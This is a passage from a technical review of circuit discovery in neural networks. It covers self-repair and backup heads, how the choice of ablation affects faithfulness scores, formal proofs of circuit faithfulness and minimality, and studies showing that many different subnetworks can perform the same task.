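A straight line does not rule out a dormant backup either. In the two-path example with X equal to 1, setting A to a dose of λ gives it the value (1 + λ)/2. The contribution of B is then 1 − A, or

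E(λ) = 0.5 − 0.5 × λ

By the definition above, B is a counterweight with a slope of −0.5. But it contributes zero at the normal dose of 1, so it doesn't oppose A there. To show that a unit opposed the verdict before the intervention, researchers need its contribution at the normal dose as well as its slope. Ahmad and colleagues have this evidence for the counterweight they feature in each model, since all four contributed negatively before the intervention.

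The name-completion circuit seems to contain both kinds of unit. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two of its name movers and tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. One of the negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely, had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, for a backup head. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, however, the backups as a group made a positive direct contribution before any removal. The recovery therefore probably comes partly from heads that oppose the correct name less and partly from heads that support it more.

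The difference affects which search will work. The hypothetical counterweight has an effect of 1 while the main unit is present and no effect once that unit is removed. Its growth score is therefore negative, and conditional co-ablation would rank it near the bottom, even though it is the reason the removal did so little damage.

The weights may offer another way to find such units. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads from it. The closer the match, the steeper the unit's slope tended to be, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. This comparison requires no ablation, so the proof about dormant backups doesn't rule it out. But it gives only a rough ranking and doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. The analyst also still has to know the core.

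### Restoring units instead of removing them

In their 2025 work on circuit completeness, Chen and colleagues look for redundancy without starting from a known primary set. They use logic gates to describe how a unit's inputs can combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate responds in proportion to how many it has.

The usual test runs the network normally but replaces the values of connections with those from a corrupted input, such as the Mary-and-John sentence with the second "John" changed to "Alice". Chen and colleagues also run the test in reverse, starting from the corrupted input and restoring one connection at a time to its normal value.

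| Gate | Effect of removing one input | Effect of restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large | None |
| OR | None | Large |
| ADDER | Partial | Partial |

The two-path network is an OR gate. Removing A from the normal run has no effect, but if X is 0 and both units are off, setting A to 1 changes the output. The same intervention identified {A, B} as the full circuit.

Different search methods make different mistakes on an OR gate. A greedy search removes whichever of A and B it tries first, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the other, because the output now depends on it. A learned mask also tends to keep only one, and its starting values determine which. A search that uses gradient estimates gives both a score of zero and drops them, which leaves a circuit that can't do the task. Redundancy can therefore make the circuit vary from one run to the next, and a penalty on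 size favors leaving out the second path.

Chen and colleagues address this by running both tests and looking for a circuit that does well on the two combined. They tried this in GPT-2 small on three tasks with three search methods, and compared circuits with the same number of connections. Removing a circuit found with both tests hurt performance on the task more than removing one found with the usual test alone, so the new circuits missed less of the redundant computation. The gap was largest for gradient estimates, as the account of OR gates predicts. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful.

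The circuits also became more consistent when the search used both tests. For name completion, learned masks with 1,000 connections differed from one another by about 90 fewer connections. The inputs to the OR gates came almost entirely from units that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, as one would expect if OR gates connect interchangeable copies. AND gates tended to combine units with different functions.

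The logic gate labels are inferred from the two tests and can be wrong. Chen and colleagues call a connection part of an OR gate if the restoring test selects it and the removal test does not. If one test selects more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label, so the researchers matched the sizes of the two circuits. There may also be gates that the two tests can't identify, such as one that responds only when exactly one of its inputs is on.

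The restoring test could also miss some of the backups involved in self-repair, because it inserts the value that a connection carries in the normal run. Both units in the two-path network are fully active in that run, so restoring either one works. But a backup head whose output rises only after the name movers are removed has a much weaker output in the normal run, so the test inserts a much weaker value.

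### A search that found no backup

Researchers who look for a backup do not always find one. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between living and non-living continuations. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can be followed by a thing, such as a light. Their score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things.

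They used integrated gradients to find circuits in four models, and for each model chose the smallest tested circuit whose faithfulness was at least 0.85. This circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They then deleted each model's circuit, ran the same search on the remaining connections, and tested the new circuits at many sizes. The highest faithfulness of any new circuit was 0.0004.

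Deleting such a large circuit could also delete any backups inside it, so Punzo and colleagues repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections. The best new circuit still reached a faithfulness of only 0.056. Removing those 20 connections from the full model reduced its faithfulness to 0.056 or less, while removing any of the other sets of 20 highly ranked connections they tried left it at 0.58 or above.

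These results are good evidence against a second compact circuit that runs separately from the first. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might still appear under a different measure of success or on different sentences, or might be spread over too many connections for their search to find.

The main circuit and a backup may also share an early step. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the highest-scoring in the animacy circuits. If the search deleted it, every later route that depends on it would fail, including any backups. The same thing could happen in GPT-2 small's name-completion task, which also depends heavily on the first MLP block. Removing that block first could disable the name movers and their backups together, making it look as if there were no backups. To test for such a backup in the animacy task, researchers could leave the early connections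 in place and remove only the later ones.

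## Whether the isolated part works as it does inside the network

The third premise is that a part which reproduces the behaviour does so in the same way as the full network. This can be false even in a network with three units. Suppose that, on some input, units A and B both output 3. Unit C outputs A − 2B, or zero if that is negative, and the network's response is B + C. In the full network, C outputs zero because 3 − 6 is negative, so the response of 3 comes entirely from B. If an analyst sets B to zero, C outputs 3 and the response is still 3. A and C therefore reproduce the response exactly, but they do so through C's output, which contributed nothing in the full network.

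### Searching for the wrong pathway

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), built a pruning procedure that deliberately looks for such routes. They worked with image classifiers whose neurons, like C, output zero when their input is negative, and they called a neuron *dead* on an image if it outputs zero for that image. Earlier researchers had searched for "critical pathways", small groups of neurons that still give the original response to one image, and assumed these carry the information the network used. Khakzar and colleagues wanted to show that matching the response doesn't guarantee this.

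Their procedure uses gradients to estimate the effect of zeroing each neuron, and scores the neuron by the size of that estimate. Ordinary pruning removes the lowest-scoring neurons first, so it removes dead neurons immediately because they always score zero. The altered procedure skips every neuron that scores zero and removes the lowest-scoring of the rest. It then recalculates the scores and repeats. Each removal changes the inputs to later neurons, so some dead neurons switch on and help to produce the response. In the three-unit example, A and C both score zero, so the procedure removes B and keeps the inactive route.

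The team ran the procedure on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with 1,000 images, and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those neurons had been dead in the intact network. Because the team designed the procedure to fail in this way, the figure shows only that such pathways exist. But an existing method, which learns a gate for each neuron much as a learned mask does, also selected dead neurons. When every gate started at 1, dead neurons made up about 8% of its selection. Starting the gates at random values produced pathways that differed more from the originally active neurons.

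Khakzar and colleagues proposed selecting neurons by their contribution instead. They score every neuron once, in the intact network, and keep those with the highest scores. One version uses the same gradient estimate and another uses integrated gradients. The analyst removes nothing before scoring, so dead neurons stay off and score zero. In the example, this method selects B.

The score's definition rules out dead neurons, so their absence isn't evidence that the method finds the right pathway. A better test restricted the network to a pathway and generated the image that excited it most. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruned pathways produced images that resembled noise.

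Selecting neurons by their contribution also has limits. To analyse a pathway, Khakzar and colleagues hold every neuron outside it at the value it had on the original image. The network then responds correctly to that image whichever neurons they choose, so the response can't show that the pathway is sufficient. Scores from the intact network can also miss dormant backups, such as A and C, which together back up B. A complete account of what the network can do should include these backups, though an explanation of this one response should leave them out.

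### What zeroing a group of neurons removes

The inactive route in the example appears when the analyst sets B to zero, a value that B may never take in normal use. The replacement value can also determine whether a group of neurons seems to matter.

In the essay *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, which the model answered with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control, but notes that the essay doesn't report how Goodfire removed the neurons, why the group had 18, or what removing smaller groups would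 do.

Yavuz examined these issues in smaller models, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities. Each question had two options, labelled A and B, and the margin compared the right letter with the wrong one. Yavuz chose 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them, and zeroing all 12 together lowered the margin by 27%.

The group passed several controls. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effects of the chosen neurons were almost perfectly additive, and smaller groups of the chosen neurons had nearly the same order of importance on reworded questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the full group lowered the margin by 24%.

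But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions left the margin almost unchanged, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The neurons behave nearly the same way on every question, with activations that typically have a size of 2.53 and differ from the average over other questions by only 0.12. Setting them to zero therefore moves them about 20 times as far as changing the question does, a dose far outside the normal range in Ahmad and colleagues' terms.

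Removing the nearly constant output of these neurons weakens the model's answers, so the model depends on them. But there is no sign that they carry information about which capital is correct. A researcher who used only zero ablation and random controls could easily have named them "capital city neurons".

### How few neurons can change an answer

For a second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions modelled on the riddle, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. The three models tested got almost all the individual facts right, but only slightly more than half of the two-step questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions that it answered correctly by a clear enough margin.

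For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last token with the values they take when the model is given only the first step of the question (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer *flips* if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so Yavuz tested them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
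|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest group that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped by either of two groups with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These neurons are more specific than those in the capital study. Replacing the same group's values on a different two-step question, with values from that question's own first step, typically lowered the margin by 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the group's own question. Replacing the values both raised the logit of "Simba" and lowered that of "Scar".

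Still, inserting values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer and doesn't require any information about Simba, so Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate name.

When many neurons each make a small contribution, two separate groups can each flip an answer without being duplicates. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two groups of five can do it without sharing a neuron. If the margin is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

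Yavuz's results fit this pattern. The full group flipped the answer to 28 questions. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The effects within each group were also roughly additive. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and identified the separate groups from the margin without checking what the model wrote.

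The study is also small. Its largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last token. Yavuz didn't test the 18 neurons from Goodfire's demonstration, so the results don't refute it. But they show why a random control isn't enough, because a control using values from other questions revealed a problem in the capital study that the random-neuron control had not.

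### When a score prefers the worse circuit

If the choice of ablation can change the apparent role of one group, it can also change which of two circuits looks better. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to this choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a faithfulness score can be higher for the worse of two circuits with the same number of units or connections.

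They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, using KL divergence. They judged its quality on 100 other prompts by how often it gave the same answer as the intact model, always using resampling as the ablation. For the task of completing a year range, they counted valid answers instead. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the lower quality gets the better faithfulness score.

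They first made circuits by hand to test the scoring separately from the search. They replaced between one part and 75% of a known circuit with parts from outside it. On four tasks in ordinary language models, including name completion, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits under resampling. For the year task, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, and the circuits that the score wrongly preferred were on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

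Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by four automated methods on the same four tasks. The losses in the table are the average drop in quality among misranked pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates (EAP) | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
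| Greedy search (ACDC) | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Learned mask (Edge-SP) | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Most of the losses under resampling are small. In name completion, each quality figure comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement values), so one changed answer changes the figure by 0.33 points. Many of these misrankings may therefore be between circuits that are about equally good. But 333 of the handmade circuits' 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

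The much higher rates under zero ablation are harder to interpret, because the measure of quality uses resampling. They show that the two ablations often rank circuits differently, but on their own they can't establish that resampling is right. Geng and colleagues found some support for their measure in ten small models built to contain a known circuit. The known circuits matched the models' answers at least 97% of the time, and measured quality generally fell as the researchers replaced more of the circuits' parts. In one of these models, zero ablation put the known circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

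They attribute the errors to *context distortion*. Replacing the units outside a circuit changes the inputs to the units inside it, as setting B to zero does to C. A circuit can then score well because it happens to work with the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the excluded connections to their values in the intact model, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, they found a partial restoration under which the score ranked the better circuit higher, on both the original and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the excluded groups of connections was enough.

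This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It's less clear that they explain all 96 errors, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair and the average difference in quality was only 3.4 points. "Better" also still means closer to the model's answers under resampling, so a circuit that reaches those answers in the wrong way could get a higher restored score.

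Using a different score didn't solve the problem either. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between automatically found circuits on the four language model tasks, the worse circuit did better on all three faithfulness scores.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Researchers normally measure faithfulness on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in a continuous range. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask the verifier to prove that

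|circuit's response to z − full network's response to z| ≤ δ

for every input z in the range, where δ is the largest difference they will accept.

This guarantee still covers only the results. In the three-unit example, suppose A and B both copy an input between 2 and 4. With B set to zero, A and C give exactly the right response over the whole range, so a verifier would certify the wrong route.

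A second, more demanding guarantee in the paper requires the circuit to stay faithful whatever values the excluded units take, as long as they could produce those values on a range of inputs. When the input is 3, replacing B's output with 2 makes C output max(0, 3 − 4), which is zero, so the response falls to 2. The route through A and C now fails if δ is less than 1. The correct circuit, B alone, passes because C stays inactive when A's output is replaced with any value from 2 to 4.

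Hadad and colleagues first compared circuits tested on individual images with circuits proved faithful over a small range around those images. For both, they used zero ablation, which sets the output of every unit outside the circuit to zero. The units were neurons for the handwritten-digit task and filters for the others. Each filter responds to one pattern across an image.

| Task | Units in network | Average size, tested circuit | Tested circuits faithful over the range | Average size, proved circuit | Average time for proof |
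|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that passed on the sampled images failed on some input very close to them, and adding a few units usually fixed this. But each circuit covers just three images and their immediate surroundings, which is far less than a task such as "recognise the digit 4". For the digits, the range allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01. Widening it to 0.05 increased the average proved circuit to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so almost none of the network could be left out.

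The second guarantee was also hard to meet without a verifier. Depending on the task, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful across the range of possible replacement values.

### Four grades of minimality

A proof of faithfulness doesn't show that every unit in the circuit is needed, since the full network is always faithful to itself. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a network that has two on/off inputs, x and y, and six units. Unit A copies y, B and C copy x, D and E turn on when x and y differ, and F is always off. The output is on when an odd number of units are on, so it always equals y.

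| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one unit is essential | A and F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | A, B and C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | B and D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | A |

In the second example, B and C cancel out like Niels and Iván's pair of units, so the circuit passes even though A alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues use a network whose response is P − Q + R to prove that such a pair can also make greedy search fail. For inputs from 0 to 1, all three units copy the input. Removing any single unit changes the response, so the search keeps all three, although R alone gives the same response as the full network.

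Greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding units to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. The example violates this condition, since R is faithful but adding P to it makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues show that the condition holds when they require both of their guarantees, under two assumptions. The range for replacement values must include the input range, and any mixture of unit values from different inputs in the input range must also be able to occur on a single input. The second assumption is strong, because units in a trained network often vary together.

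Under the same condition, they can also search for the smallest faithful circuit by looking for groups of units whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each such group, so the smallest set of units that includes one from every group is the smallest faithful circuit. With only some of the groups, the method still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In experiments on the digit network, some circuits from the greedy search reached that limit, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful.

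The stricter grades take more computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced the quasi-minimal grade and a binary search for reaching it. On a graph like GPT-2 small's, with about 32,000 connections, that search would need about 15 tests of faithfulness. One pass of greedy search would need 32,000, and repeating the passes until the circuit is locally minimal could take around 500 million. Finding the smallest circuit may require checking a number of groups of connections that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Hadad and colleagues cite Adolfi and colleagues among those who have shown that computing explanations with formal guarantees is often intractable.

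Each test can also be slow if it requires a proof. Verifying networks of the kind used here is NP-hard, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but transformers are still very hard to verify. The largest network in which Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits had 72 filters.

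## Whether a task has one subnetwork or many

The fourth premise is that a task has only one subnetwork, or nearly so. The network with two parallel paths violates this premise by design, since either path alone reproduces the output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks violate it too. They trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

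### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 always gave the right answer.

They then interpreted each of the 85 as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if any output above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. An interpretation passed if each neuron's gate followed from the gates of the neurons feeding it. The 85 subnetworks had 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

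Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR: "at least one input is on, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted a match between gates and neurons as valid if changing a gate's value in the algorithm always affected the output in the same way as the corresponding change to the neurons. They found valid matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

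As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

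These counts exaggerate the number of separate mechanisms, because a working subnetwork with one harmless connection added counts as a second one. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the problem also appeared in a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

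### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a task has many circuits could mean any of three things:

- Many subnetworks *can do* the task, in the sense that each gives the right answers when run alone.
- The intact network *uses* several separate routes at once.
- The network contains several *algorithms*, which reach the answer by different methods.

A network can satisfy one of these without the others. The network with 200 small contributors contains an enormous number of subnetworks that can do the task, but it performs a single computation. The network with two parallel paths uses two routes, but both follow the same algorithm. Researchers can also find a working subnetwork by masking a random network, even though the network has never used that subnetwork for anything.

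Researchers can show that a subnetwork is able to do the task by running it alone. They need measurements from the intact network to show that the network uses that subnetwork, and they need to interpret two subnetworks to show that they follow different algorithms.

### Searching for subnetworks that do not overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for alternative subnetworks in GPT-2 small. They used a learned mask over connections and set everything outside the mask to zero. They call the result a *sheaf*: a subnetwork that does the task alone and without which the rest of the network fails. After each search, they added a penalty to the next one:

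overlap penalty = λ × (sum of the mask values of connections already found) ÷ (number of connections in the network)

This penalizes a connection from an earlier subnetwork more than a new one, so the search tends to reuse a connection only if replacing it with new ones would incur a higher total penalty.

For name completion, this produced two subnetworks that both scored 100%. The score is the share of sentences for which the right name gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would give 50%.

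| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 connections, 4.1% of the 2,351 in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, pairs of subnetworks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and all the subnetworks scored above 91%. Without the penalty, two name-completion searches from different starting values found subnetworks that overlapped by 18.5%.

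The overlap is much higher when measured by units, at 64%. But each subnetwork has connections to around 70% of the network's units, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. The two subnetworks differ mainly in how they connect the units.

The subnetworks from 20 searches with the penalty had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Appearing in all 20 is a strict test, because a connection that each search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in every one. Still, the 7,382 connections appeared in an average of only 2.5 searches each, so the searches were finding different sets.

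This is strong evidence that many subnetworks can do the task. Chen and colleagues also claim that these subnetworks are all active when the model runs normally, and are not just backups. Their removal results make that doubtful. If A and B were separate routes, the model should still work through B after losing A. But removing A drops accuracy to 46.2%, even though it leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections and the rest of the network in place. Either B needs some of the 96 connections it shares with A, or the rest of the network overrides B.

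### A subnetwork with three connections

The few connections that all 20 subnetworks share turn out to be very important. By themselves, those 11 connections still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then searched among them for the smallest subnetwork that still worked, and found one with only three connections, which scored 86.7%:

input → first MLP block → layer 10 head 7 → output

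Removing these three connections from the subnetworks found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, which is close to guessing. So although the subnetworks differ in most of their connections, they depend on the same three.

Layer 10 head 7 is a surprising head to find in this chain, because Wang and colleagues list it as one of the two negative name movers, which attend to the right name and make it *less* likely. A plausible explanation is that the subnetwork has changed what the head does. The chain keeps only the head's value input, which supplies the information it copies, and zeroes the query and key inputs. Without those, the head can't distinguish between tokens and should attend equally to them all. If it lowers the logit of every name it reads, it lowers "John" twice, because "John" occurs twice, and "Mary" only once, which leaves "Mary" ahead.

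Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation. One test would be to give the subnetwork sentences that repeat both names. If the explanation is right, the subnetwork should do no better than chance on them, because it completes names by counting them, using a head that works against the right name in the intact model. The third premise, that the isolated part works as it does inside the network, would then clearly fail, and the 20 subnetworks might succeed because of a shortcut that zero ablation created.

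Chen and colleagues also cut the three connections in the full model, leaving everything else running.

| Connections cut | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But the pattern is hard to understand because the three connections form a chain. Cutting any one of them already stops the signal along the chain, so a second cut should make little further difference to that signal. The extra damage must involve other routes, since the first MLP block and the head both have many other connections. Yet cutting the last two connections affects only one head, which normally works against the right name. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain why this makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one on more than two-thirds of sentences.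 Until someone explains it, the table is weak evidence about which connections the model needs.

Their other argument is that a search can succeed with all three connections forbidden, but it did so only when they split the sentences by whether the right name comes first or second. On the full task, the search never found a subnetwork that scored above 80%. Splitting the sentences makes the task much easier, because a subnetwork can then always answer with the first name, or always with the second, without identifying which name is repeated. These results don't show that the original task has a good solution without the three connections.

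### Why coincidences should be common

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a model should contain many subnetworks with little overlap. They attribute this to superposition, by which they mean that many connections' contributions add up in the same output. For example, if five connections contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a margin, then the first alone, the second with the fifth, and the third with the fourth each total 5, and these sets share no connections.

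The general argument has three steps:

1. Count the possible subnetworks. With E removable parts there are 2 to the power of E, so the number doubles with every part added.
2. Compare this with the number of outputs that can be told apart at a given precision. If there are more subnetworks than distinguishable outputs, at least two subnetworks must give nearly the same output. If there are enough more, some such pair must have little overlap.
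3. Show that the answers match. If the full network's top answer leads by γ and a subnetwork changes every logit by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same.

The argument leaves out normalisation and assumes that contributions add up linearly. In removal experiments on real models, effects often don't add up this way. A more serious gap is that the counting step shows only that two subnetworks resemble each other, and both could be equally bad at the task. To conclude that they perform well, the proof assumes that a subnetwork's logits stay close to the full network's.

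The counting step also guarantees less as researchers measure more outputs. The proof treats the outputs of whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the removable parts. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so it has 2^156 subnetworks. Even if each measured output could take only two distinguishable values, 156 outputs would allow as many different results as there are subnetworks, and a test on a few hundred sentences measures more than 156 outputs. Some subnetworks may still give identical results, but the counting step no longer guarantees it.

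### What the circuit has to reproduce

If many subnetworks pass because the tests are weak, fewer should pass more demanding tests. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this from Edge Pruning, another learned-mask method, which uses resampling instead of zero ablation. They ran it repeatedly on name completion, with the goal of either getting the answer right or matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

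| | Right answer only | Full output distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of connections | 320 | 499 |
| Connections common to all runs | 35 | 226 |
| Lowest overlap between two runs | 0.064 | 0.340 |
| Average accuracy | 98.7% | 97.0% |

The runs agreed far more when they had to match the full distribution. The connections common to all runs made up 45% of an average circuit, compared with 11% when only the answer counted. The difference was similar for a task of completing Python documentation, where the lowest overlap was 0.344 compared with 0.109.

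Chen and colleagues interpret the greater agreement as a side effect of matching the whole distribution, which they think forces the search to keep connections that maintain the model's output in general and have little to do with the task. That may be true of some of those connections. But a circuit that only has to choose between two names can do so in ways the full model doesn't, as the three-connection subnetwork probably does. Matching the whole distribution is the harder test, and it is more relevant for explaining the model. Even so, it doesn't identify a unique circuit, since two circuits that pass it may share only about a third of their connections.

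The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits found for a task overlap. ACDC, the greedy search, gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The connections common to all runs made up about half of an average circuit with resampling, but about 14% with zero ablation.

### Different circuits with a shared core

Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. The input is five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each of these five conditions in five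 Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits, 15 for each model.

The average overlap between circuits in the same model ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, and was lower in larger models. The circuits showed little sign of specialising in common or rare words. Those from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than those from different bands, but by at most 0.032, and even circuits from the same band differed considerably.

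To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted each model's connections by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. Those that appeared in all five recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding those that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. In those models, the connections that most of the circuits share are therefore enough for nearly all of their performance. This is a reason not to judge how much the 20 name-completion searches have in common by the 11 connections that appear in all of them.

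The connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit helped the other conditions almost as much as their own. Adding them to the connections common to all five circuits raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. Adding the same number of random connections had almost no effect. The circuits therefore seem to contain different selections from a shared set of useful connections.

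There is also some evidence that they use the same algorithm. The shared core contains most of the heads known to copy sequences. These are heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were part of the core common to every condition. To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The same procedure correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

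The usual way of testing circuits can hide these differences. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, many evaluations leave all of that head's outgoing connections intact. In the largest model, leaving them intact raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect.

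The results are compatible with the finding that many subnetworks can do a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but not the method, and never made the search avoid circuits it had already found. Their results show that one method, used in one way, repeatedly finds the same core on a simple task, and that a difference in connections is not enough to infer a difference in mechanism.

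### When analysts make different choices

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one. This concern motivated *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which kept the task fixed, using name completion in GPT-2 small, and varied seven of the analyst's choices, including the search objective, the ablation, the score and the size cut-off. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

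A fixed rule produced a short description of each circuit's size and the layers it mainly uses. Two analysts with different settings would have reached different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description was of a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, followed by a small circuit concentrated in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

Much of this disagreement is about size. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even when a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the two overlap by only 0.1%. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements. Two analysts then disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits give some information about where the computation happens, but not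 enough for two analysts to be confident that they will agree.

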